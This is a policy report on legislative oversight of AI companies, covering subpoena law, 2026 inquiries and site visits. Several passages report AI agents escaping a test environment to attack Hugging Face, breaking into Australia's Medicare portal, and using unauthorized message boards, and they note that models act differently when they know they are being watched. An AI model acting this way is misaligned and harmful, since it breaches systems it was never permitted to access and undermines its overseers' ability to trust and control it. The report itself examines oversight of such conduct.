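John Watkins, a union organizer, tested the second limit in April 1954. He told a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past cooperation with the Communist Party but refused to say whether people who had since left the movement had been members. A court convicted him of contempt and sentenced him to a $100 fine and a year in prison, but suspended both and put him on probation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watkins v. United States* (1957).

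The Supreme Court held in *Watkins* that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure." It also held that a witness facing prosecution must be able to tell what the committee is investigating and how a question relates to it. If the witness objects that a question is irrelevant and the subject is not already clear, the committee must explain the connection on the record.

A committee can usually explain why a question is relevant, so *Watkins* helps witnesses most when the committee is careless. In *Deutch v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside another conviction because prosecutors had not proved that the questions were relevant. Frank Wilkinson lost his case the same year because the Court found that his questioners had made the relevance clear. An AI committee could meet the requirement by stating that it was examining serious model failures in order to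 write a reporting law, and by linking each question to that aim.

Other objections have had mixed success. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld a subpoena for "all records, correspondence and memoranda" of an organization on the subjects under inquiry, so a broad request can be lawful. But in 1963 it overturned a conviction because a committee had broken its own rule on when to close a hearing. The Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on free-speech grounds. The stricter test it set in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) appears to cover only demands for a president's personal records, so it would rarely help an AI company.

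An executive can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate him, but a corporation has no such right under long-standing case law, so the company would still have to produce its records. Congress can ask a court to order the executive to testify with immunity, which stops prosecutors from using his answers against him. The request needs a majority vote of the chamber or a two-thirds vote of the committee, and the attorney general can delay the order for up to 20 days.

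### Secrets, legal advice and model weights

A company cannot legally refuse a congressional subpoena just because it has marked the documents "confidential." Federal courts have held that agencies and private parties cannot withhold papers from Congress merely because a law bars their release to the public. Giving them to a committee does not count as public release. The Trade Secrets Act, which companies sometimes cite, restricts federal officers and employees, and the Congressional Research Service found nothing in the act's history to suggest that it was meant to apply to Congress.

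A developer that has promised a customer not to disclose an incident can ask for a "friendly subpoena," which gives it legal cover to hand over information it was already willing to provide.

Companies still have reason to fear leaks. House committees normally need a majority vote to release material received in closed session. But the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company could not sue a senator who read its trade secret aloud on the Senate floor.

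Legal advice is more contested. Courts protect confidential communications between lawyers and clients, but *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) notes that committees claim the right to decide whether to honor that privilege. In *Mazars* the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long kept such privileges, but the remark was not binding and Congress does not accept that it settled the matter. In practice committees consider how much they need the document and whether they can get it elsewhere, and they often respect a well-founded claim of privilege.

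Attorney-client privilege matters for AI incidents because a developer may ask outside lawyers to run its internal investigation. The lawyers' advice could be privileged, but the facts of the incident would not be, even in court. A log that engineers keep in their normal work does not become legal advice when someone sends it to a lawyer. Companies also worry that voluntarily giving Congress privileged papers could forfeit the privilege in later private lawsuits, so they may prefer to wait for a subpoena.

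Model weights are the numbers a developer produces by training a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. No rule clearly exempts weights from a subpoena, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. But a committee would need computers and specialists to learn anything from them, and its copy would be another one that someone could steal. A sensible committee would ask for test results instead, or ask the developer to let CAISI or an outside evaluator run tests and report back.

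Security details, such as a flaw the company has not yet fixed, call for similar care. Staff can accept documents with passages blacked out, read them in a supervised room without taking copies, or hear about them in a closed session. The law requires none of these arrangements, and the committee decides which to accept. It should insist on a description of every passage the company removes, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the passage was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment.

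A developer cannot classify its own research, because the classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That could include the results of a secret government test of a company's model. Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see classified information, but their staff do, and the executive branch claims the final say on whether a member needs to know something. Classification is probably not a legal reason to withhold information from Congress, but disputes over access and storage can delay its delivery.

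### Other legislatures

Most leading developers are foreign companies to legislators outside the United States, which limits what those legislators can demand.

| Legislature | Reach over a foreign company | Evidence under oath | Punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Congress | People and records in the United States | Yes | Prosecution or a court order |
| Australian Senate committees | People and records in Australia | Yes | The Senate can impose fines or jail |
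| UK select committees | People and records in the United Kingdom | Yes, but rarely | In practice, a reprimand from the House of Commons |
| European Parliament | Invitation only | No | Loss of access passes for lobbyists |
| New York City Council | Mainly people and records in New York State | Yes | A court order, with penalties for defying it |

Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 lets the Senate jail a person for up to six months or fine a corporation up to A$25,000. That fine is too small to matter much to a large developer. A Senate committee can summon the company's local manager, who may know little about a model that colleagues trained in California.

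The House of Commons once punished reluctant witnesses severely. In 1835 it sent an official of the Orange Institution, a Protestant society, to Newgate Prison for withholding a book of letters, as Chief Justice Earl Warren recounted in *Watkins*. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee. The Commons formally admonished him the next year, but he still did not appear.

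British committees can be more effective when the evidence is in Britain. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, declined one committee's repeated invitations to testify. That November the committee learned that the head of an American software company that was suing Facebook was visiting London with some of Facebook's internal documents. It ordered him to hand them over and published many of them in December.

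The European Parliament has to rely on persuasion and embarrassment. It withdrew Monsanto's lobbying passes in 2017 and Amazon's in 2024 after the companies failed to attend hearings. New York's city council has more power to compel testimony, since the city's charter lets council committees subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath. But the council has to ask a state court to enforce a subpoena, which would be hard to do against a developer with no staff or records in New York.

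### An incident log, from first letter to court order

Suppose the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations writes to a developer on January 15, 2027, asking for the past year's log of safety incidents. The subcommittee has had a similar dispute with Backpage, a classified-advertising website. In 2015 it began asking how the company screened advertisements for sex trafficking, and Backpage resisted all the way to the Supreme Court.

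| Step | Backpage | The incident log at the same pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First request | April 15, 2015 | January 15, 2027 |
| First subpoena | July 7, 2015 | Early April 2027 |
| Senate votes to sue | March 17, 2016 | Mid-December 2027 |
| Judge orders compliance | August 5, 2016 | Early May 2028 |
| Supreme Court refuses to delay the order | September 13, 2016 | Mid-June 2028 |

The developer would probably start by offering a briefing. By February its lawyers might propose that two staffers read the log at the company's office, with customers' names and unfixed security flaws blacked out. If the subcommittee accepted, it could learn most of what it wanted within about six weeks.

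If the developer offered only a summary, the chair could issue a subpoena in April. The company might object that the request was too broad and the log contained trade secrets and legal advice. The chair would explain why the log was relevant, perhaps narrow the request, and overrule the remaining objections. The subcommittee did much the same with Backpage, replacing its first subpoena with a narrower one in October 2015. The Senate then voted 96 to 0 to sue, with no party split to help the company. A developer with allies in the Senate could take longer to defeat.

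The Senate can vote for criminal contempt much sooner. In 2024 it voted to hold Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, in contempt two months after a committee voted to subpoena him. But after a contempt vote against the AI executive, prosecutors would decide whether to prosecute, and the subcommittee might still not have the log.

Some cases have taken longer than Backpage. Almost 33 months passed between the Senate's order to arrest Mally Daugherty and the Supreme Court's ruling in *McGrain*. The House also faces a deadline, because its subpoenas lapse when each Congress ends. It subpoenaed McGahn in April 2019 but did not interview him until June 2021, after an election and a new subpoena. The Senate continues from one Congress to the next, and the Court ruled in *McGrain* that the Senate's case against Daugherty had not lapsed when the Congress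 changed.

By June 2028 the developer would probably have replaced the models in the log. The records could still help senators write a law or show that an executive had misled them, but they would be of little use against a current danger. A subcommittee worried about a current danger should probably accept the supervised reading in February, even with some passages blacked out, and keep the subpoena for whatever the company refused to show.

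## What have inquiries into AI companies brought out?

Inquiries into AI companies in 2026 brought out little new technical information about the models. They revealed more about when people learned of a problem and whom they told. Nearly all relied on letters, interviews and hearings, and none appears to have gone before a judge yet.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

After the July attack on Hugging Face, which began when models OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment, Democrats in the House minority were among the first to write to the company. On July 31 House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. They were concerned that the company had apparently failed to notice and stop the attack as it happened. On August 10 a group led by Greg Casar of Texas asked for the company's internal logs by August 24. In their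 letter, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar published, they also called for hearings and a full investigation.

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late, and provided only some of the logs, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). In a second letter, also from Casar's office, the members wrote that the reply pointed them to a conference talk, a blog post and assessments by two outside research groups. All were already public.

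Two researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved and worked together. METR took no payment for the work. Casar told Altman that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, drew much of his material from METR's assessment, published on August 26. He opened an investigation on September 9 with 16 questions for Altman and a deadline of October 1. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), his requests included a full timeline, source code, logs, internal communications and OpenAI's agreements with its outside investigators.

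Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the investigators could not query the model involved in 95% of the attack activity. His most serious charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR had not determined when OpenAI found out. METR's researchers looked mainly at one week in July and did not review OpenAI's own investigation. Internal messages could probably show when the company knew, but outsiders can get them only if the company agrees or someone compels it to hand them over.

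OpenAI responded publicly through a spokesman, who told reporters that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Neither OpenAI nor Hawley seems to have published a reply to the 16 questions, though the company may have answered them privately. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright, predicted in September that the company would not comply.

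Hawley had limited power to insist on answers because he could not issue a subpoena alone. He will lose the chair in January, but his successor could send the same questions.

Two Democratic senators also wrote to Altman. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut set a deadline of September 24, according to TechSpot, and asked about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on outside investigators. He also raised reports that OpenAI's newest model was even harder to audit (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026). No reply to him appears to be public either.

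Chris Van Hollen of Maryland instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models, Boston 25 News reported. The company's spokesman answered him and Hawley with the same statement, and it is unclear whether any agency received access. Government specialists could interpret technical records better than most senators' staff and could keep the sensitive parts secret, but the public would then learn only what the agencies chose to release.

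Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, a day before his deadline for OpenAI, so the senators did not have the company's answers unless it had replied early. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that AI agents now work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use other AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

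Hawley spent much of the hearing arguing that developers should be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety accord as unenforceable. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. It may have brought the attack to a wider audience, but it added little new information about it. This is not surprising, since Painter runs the organization whose findings Hawley had already quoted in his letter.

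### Four companies in New York, and one empty chair

The New York City Council called AI companies to a hearing on October 5, after a month of public argument about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Much of that argument began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Julie Menin, the council's speaker, wanted the companies to explain the risks under oath and comment on proposed city laws.

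Meta agreed to come in late September. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to a CNBC report that Ya Libnan (2026) republished. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even though the council had subpoenaed it the week before. Menin said the council would take the matter to court.

The threat of a subpoena seems to have worked on companies that wanted to look cooperative. A company that did not mind bad publicity could ignore the subpoena itself, at least until a judge became involved.

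Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The other three companies sent policy officials. Menin asked who would be liable if a model caused serious financial harm or a death, and was frustrated not to get a direct answer. She concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of "something cataclysmic happening", and called their answers "troubling at best".

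The witnesses did not put a number on the risk, which is understandable because nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. But people who work on the problem do make estimates. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon told the council he thought that, on the current path, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI.

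A company does not have to adopt one employee's guess as its official view. The council could still have asked each witness factual questions: whether the company makes such estimates internally, what range its researchers give, and what figure would make it stop.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

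Australia's parliament set up a committee on AI in August, with members from both main parties. The head of the inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology at the hearing in Sydney on October 6.

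Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company now believed it should notify people early, even with partial information. He also said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. That would help explain why the company sent its warning to a general inbox for security tips and not to a minister.

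Kwon agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed it. This is a problem for fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected parties to report harm. The agency was the victim and had its own security staff, yet it apparently noticed nothing for almost three months.

Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to keep models aligned with what people intend, and that this share had risen substantially. The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said that new real-time monitoring had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified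 that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems.

These are mostly the companies' own claims. The committee could not check them during the hearing, although New South Wales could presumably confirm when it received its warning.

Seven weeks later, on November 23, a minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. These are the best evidence about the delay, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what.

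| Date, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw |
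| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days between recording the breach and reporting it. The government then took nine days to get the news from a shared inbox to the prime minister's office. An inquiry that questioned only the company would probably have missed the government's part in the delay, because Kwon had no reason to know how an Australian agency handled its mail. The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

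Soon after the hearing, on October 12, the committee wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted Australian security agencies to get early access to new models trained in the country.

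On November 10 the government announced that it would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce the rules. The committee then published a final report with 46 recommendations, which the law firm Piper Alderman summarizes in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to the companies and Parliament to have a permanent committee on AI. It also recommends barring regulators from using companies' mandatory reports of possible unauthorized activity to penalize them, though regulators could still investigate independently. Neither the government's plan nor the committee's recommendations are law yet.

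Australia got an appearance by a senior OpenAI executive, an apology and, within five weeks of the hearing, a government commitment to regulate, even though its committee has less power over an American company than the US Senate does. One likely reason is that OpenAI wanted Australia to change its copyright law. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee in writing that the country would need to do so to attract data centers and model training. The government was also both the victim and the regulator, so it needed little persuading that the problem was real.

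### Job figures from data centers

Senators spent about a year examining how data centers affect nearby communities, surveying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix. Developers routinely promoted the number of construction jobs a project would create, but many refused to disclose how many permanent jobs remained once it was running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*, which relays a report in *Time*.

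The few companies that gave figures reported about one permanent job for each megawatt of capacity. A 100-megawatt site, which uses about as much electricity as 100,000 homes, would employ about 100 people. The ratio is useful to a town council weighing a tax break, but it may be too high, because companies with fewer jobs per megawatt had more reason not to give figures.

The companies were more forthcoming about electricity. They said they would pay the direct costs of connecting their sites, but not for new power plants and transmission lines that might also serve other customers. The senators also found that sales-tax exemptions for computer equipment may be worth more than the property-tax breaks that critics usually notice, because operators keep replacing their hardware.

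Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen, who commented publicly on the findings, are in the minority until January. A new committee chair could subpoena the missing figures, but a state or city could get them sooner by withholding a tax break until the company provides them.

### Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia's chips run many of the leading frontier models, though the company does not train them. The inquiry into Nvidia shows how several kinds of session can work together.

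The inquiry followed reports in October that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. US officials suspected her of working with Chinese intelligence, though nobody has publicly proved this. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. On December 1, Huang sat for a long closed interview with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a House select committee on China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, followed on December 2. Huang then testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

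Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said members most often heard Huang say "I do not recall" or "I don't know" in the closed interview. Members told reporters that Teter then contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said, for example, that Teter had testified that the former Megaspeed executive asked Huang for a job at Nvidia, which Huang had not mentioned the day before.

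Interviewing two people separately seems to have worked better here than questioning one of them for longer. But the public could not judge the contradictions for itself, because the first accounts of the interviews came from the members who had conducted them.

In November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He later testified at the Senate hearing that Teter had already put Megaspeed on Nvidia's list of barred customers in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said that he could not remember when he learned of the ban, and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

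Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

Before and during the hearings, Nvidia announced two new posts, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. The prospect of testifying probably encouraged some of these changes. But Nvidia had also lost about $1 trillion in market value and faced new export rules, so the hearings cannot explain all of them.

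Congress heard less from the government than from the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses chip exports, was at one point due to testify at the Senate hearing but did not stay on the witness list. The House Intelligence Committee took no part in the interviews. Its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, said its members were uniquely well placed to question Huang because they receive regular intelligence briefings, and he blamed their chairman for keeping them out.

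*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), which tracks the investigations that members have promised for 2027, includes both Lutnick's absence and Himes's complaint. Four of its six entries dated November 24 to December 1 concern Nvidia. In one, four senior House Democrats ask Trump what he knew about Huang's relationship and when he knew it, and request a reply by December 8. The other two entries concern Google's treatment of schools and companies that supply surveillance tools to the Department of Homeland Security.

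The tracker is a good record of what members intend to investigate, but they often promise more investigations than their staff can conduct. Their attention also shifted quickly. In September the main subject was what OpenAI's agents had done, and by the end of November it was one executive and his customers.

### Should the doors be open?

Huang had visited the Senate a year earlier, in December 2025, while he was lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China. He met Republicans on the Banking Committee behind closed doors. They left out Democrats, who asked for public testimony instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

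Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called the meeting with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang "a very healthy discussion". Most of the other senators who attended would not talk about it. John Kennedy of Louisiana told the Associated Press that he stayed away because he did not consider Huang an objective source (The Japan News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race*, 2025).

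Nvidia had barred Megaspeed six months before that meeting. Outsiders cannot tell whether any senator asked Huang about diverted chips or, if one did, whether he answered fully. The Democrats who had to vote on the same export policy could not tell either.

In 2023, Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from technology executives and other guests. The forums were the Senate's largest experiment with private sessions on AI. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Schumer published a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, but Congress did little to act on it.

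Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had objected to the forums before they began. In their November 30 article, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that executives got extraordinary access to senators while outsiders could not assess the executives' claims. The Senate has released no comprehensive record of the discussions. Hickok and Rotenberg also partly blame the secrecy for the failure of several AI bills, saying the press and public had little chance to understand the proposals.

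The complaint about the missing record is convincing. A senator who relied on an executive's private assurance in 2023 cannot easily show in 2026 that it was wrong. Warren could confront Huang with his words about diversion because he said them in a public interview.

Their argument about the failed bills is weaker. Public attention may help a bill, but it does not reliably get it passed. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly despite many public hearings.

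There is a reasonable case for privacy, most commonly that it encourages candor. An engineer might admit in private that her team does not understand why a safeguard failed, but a company lawyer would probably stop her from saying so on television. The forums were also meant to teach senators about a new subject, and some people ask better basic questions when nobody is filming them. But Huang's memory was no better in his closed interview, which is a reason not to expect too much from privacy. A witness who fears prosecution or a shareholder lawsuit has reasons to be careful in private too.

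The security argument is stronger. A developer should not describe an unfixed flaw in public, and intelligence officials cannot discuss their sources in public either. Members can handle this by hearing the sensitive material in private and the rest in public. After Huang's reinstatement, Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked for a classified briefing as well as sworn testimony from Huang and two cabinet secretaries.

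Public hearings also reward members who perform for the cameras. On December 3 senators spent some of their limited time on Huang's private life, and one made a joke about it. Warren opened by saying that the main questions were about other matters. The performance was annoying, but the hearing was still of some use because it produced Huang's sworn account of when Nvidia barred Megaspeed.

Meeks's position is probably the most sensible. He called the transcribed interview of Huang "critical to our oversight efforts" but said it should not replace a public hearing. Staff can use a closed interview to learn the details and find contradictions, and members can then question the witness about the important ones in public. This works only if members of both political parties attend the closed session and somebody keeps a transcript, which the committee can release once security no longer requires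 secrecy. Only Republicans attended their 2025 meeting with Huang, and the forums left no full public record.

Lau and colleagues report that Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1. Schumer organized the forums, and as leader he will have a large say in how the new majority studies AI.

### Compared with what was already public

| Inquiry | Already public | What the inquiry added |
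| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood on the scale and course of the attack | Almost nothing that the public has seen |
| New York City Council | Researchers' warnings about catastrophe | No company would estimate the risk under oath |
| Australian committee and senators | The breach, and a written apology from OpenAI | Reasons for OpenAI's delay, and a dated record of the government's own |
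| Data centers | Companies' promises of construction jobs | About one permanent job per megawatt, from the few that answered |
| Nvidia | Press reports about Megaspeed, and Huang's denial of diversion | Huang's sworn account, and reported contradictions from his own lawyer |

Three researchers who spent six days inside OpenAI revealed more to the public about the Hugging Face attack than all the letters from Congress had by early December. They had technical skill and direct access, which OpenAI had agreed to give them. House members, without that access, asked for some of the same records and received links to the researchers' work.

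The evaluators are not a substitute for a committee. According to Hawley, OpenAI controlled what they saw and redacted important details. The evaluators also warned that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. They studied what the agents did but had no mandate to find out which managers knew about it or who decided to keep the tests running.

Australia's experience suggests that a committee should also look for a company's correspondence in government files, which a minister can release without the company's consent. Those files would probably contain little about events that stayed inside OpenAI. METR noted that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, two months before the attack, but this fell outside its assessment. A committee with subpoena power could ask for the messages that OpenAI's staff sent about those boards between May and July.

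## What can legislators learn by visiting a laboratory or data center?

Legislators who visit a data center can confirm that it exists, estimate how much computing equipment it can run and see whether its owner guards it carefully. They can't see what the models trained there can do. In the United States, they need the owner's permission to enter, and owners sometimes refuse.

### Arranging a visit

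A committee chair can approve an official trip for members or send staff alone, and the committee pays. The committee can also hold a field hearing, which is a formal hearing outside Washington with witnesses and a transcript, and tour a nearby site the same day. Members can travel without a committee and charge the trip to their office allowance. A company can also invite members and offer to pay.

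Ethics rules are strictest about trips that companies pay for. Members and staff need approval from their chamber's ethics committee and must normally request it 30 days ahead. A company that employs federal lobbyists, as the largest AI developers do, can generally pay only for a trip built around a one-day event, and its lobbyists can't come along. The traveler must then disclose what the company spent. A tour in a member's own district involves little travel, so it usually avoids most of this paperwork.

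The host normally chooses what visitors see, regardless of who pays for the trip. Legislative staff are more likely to learn something useful if they agree in advance on which rooms they will enter and whom they will meet, and if they bring an engineer who can tell what the tour leaves out.

Members of Congress have no general right to enter private premises. A committee can subpoena testimony and records, but it cannot use a subpoena to enter a building. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also protects businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refused, even though a statute authorized the inspection. The Court has made exceptions for closely regulated industries such as mining, but frontier AI is not regulated that closely. British select committees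 can travel on official business, but they also rely on the host's consent.

### Visits to AI sites in 2025 and 2026

Detailed public accounts of legislators' visits to AI developers and data centers seem to be scarce, in the United States and elsewhere. Members who travel at public expense have to account for the money, but they are not required to publish what they saw.

On July 28, 2026, state legislators visited a data center site in Salem Township, Pennsylvania, that Amazon will use. They sit on the board of the Center for Rural Pennsylvania, a taxpayer-funded agency that does research for the state legislature, and had arranged the visit beforehand. According to The Center Square's *State lawmakers show up for data center tour and can’t go inside* (2026), they saw open ground, partly built shells and some buildings that looked finished, but the people in charge wouldn't let them into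 the finished ones.

Eddie Pashinski, a Democratic representative, said, "We wanted to go inside the ones that were complete." Gene Yaw, the Republican senator who chairs the board, said that refusing entry was standard in the industry and that he understood the security concern to an extent, but he still wanted to see inside.

The refusal became public the next day at a hearing the center held in Bloomsburg. One witness said that Pennsylvania would have to change its tax laws to collect nearly as much revenue from data centers as Virginia does. A local codes official wanted the state's environmental regulator to be more open about permits. The legislators probably learned more from these witnesses than from seeing the grounds.

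Companies are more welcoming when they have a case to make. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the committee that handles much of the Senate's AI legislation, joined OpenAI's Sam Altman at a press event at the Stargate data center in Abilene. Cruz had introduced a bill earlier that month to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, so the visit can't have prompted it. Reporters also depend on invitations. *It took 3 months to get inside this massive Texas data center* (Macias, 2026) describes a tour of a site whose builder was promoting the wider benefits of data centers.

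National laboratories should be easier for members of Congress to visit, because the federal government owns most of them and Congress funds their work. They can also prepare members to visit a private site. According to FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*, Oak Ridge has set up an institute that studies cooling, computer design and grid connections, and that will test designs on simulated equipment. Because its engineers have no data center to promote, they could give a committee disinterested advice on what to look for in one.

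### One day at a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a committee and an engineer spend a day at a data center that can supposedly draw 100 megawatts. They start at the substation, where plates on the transformers show their capacity. They then walk through a hall and count the racks, which are cabinets full of chips.

Legislators can check a site's chip count against its power supply. One common type of Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts. If cooling and other losses add a fifth, each rack needs about 144 kilowatts, so a site with 100 megawatts could run about 690 racks, or 50,000 chips. If a guide claimed the site was running 100,000 of these chips, the figure would be wrong or would include buildings with another power supply.

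| The company's claim | What visitors can check that day | What else they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site can draw 100 megawatts | Transformer capacity | The utility's connection agreement and meter readings |
| It holds 50,000 chips | The number of racks, and the contents of a few | An inventory and purchase records |
| It uses little water | The type of cooling equipment | A year of water bills |
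| It will employ 100 people permanently | How many people are on shift | Payroll records |
| Nobody could steal a model from it | Guards, locks and badge checks | Network logs and a test by hired hackers |
| The chips are training a particular model | Almost nothing | Logs of the jobs the chips ran |
| Staff can stop a training run immediately | A drill, if the company agrees to one | Records of past stops, and interviews with engineers |
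| The model has had no serious failures | Nothing | Incident logs, internal messages and outside tests |

Physical claims are the easiest to check, though some can be checked by phone. Eric Masanet, an environmental scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told a House hearing that very few operators disclose their energy and water use and that some report no data at all. A member could request a year of bills without visiting, but an operator might find it more awkward to refuse on site, with local officials listening.

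Visits to a developer's offices are less informative in one way, because there is little equipment to inspect. The company will probably show a demonstration instead, and it chooses the task. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond by voice to live footage. Google later acknowledged that it had used still images and typed prompts. Even an unedited demonstration could mislead a legislator just as easily if the staff had rehearsed a task that the model usually gets right.

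Visitors can ask to choose the task themselves, run it ten times and see the failures. This helps them judge what a product does, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model behaves well unsupervised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of being tested or overseen affects how they behave. A demonstration for senators may resemble a test, so a model may behave differently there than it does unsupervised.

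The best reason to visit an office is to talk to the employees. An engineer can explain which system records a model's actions, who reads the alerts and what happened the last time somebody wanted to stop a run. Engineers may be less open with a manager in the room, so committee staff should ask to meet some employees alone and leave contact details with the others.

A visit can also help legislators make more specific requests later. A committee that knows the name of the monitoring system and the team that runs it can ask for six weeks of the system's alerts. Without those details, it might ask for "all safety records" and spend months arguing over what that means. But a tour alone shows visitors where the money went, not whether the technology will work, which is about as much as Albert Engel knew after he saw Oak Ridge in 1945.

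### A right of entry in a spending law

Congress can give its members a right to enter facilities it funds. Since 2020, it has included a funding limitation in the Department of Homeland Security's yearly appropriations that bars the department from using the money to keep members of Congress from entering immigrant detention facilities to conduct oversight. Members don't have to give notice.

The clause, known as Section 527, has two other features that would be useful for AI. It covers facilities that companies run for the department as well as those the department runs itself. It also addresses staged tours by forbidding temporary changes that would alter what a visiting member sees. Colorado Politics' *Judge nixes latest policy requiring 7 days' notice for Congress members* (2026) reports that Representative Jason Crow's office regularly publishes reports on conditions at a privately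 run detention center in his Colorado district. Repeated visits like these show changes that a single tour would miss.

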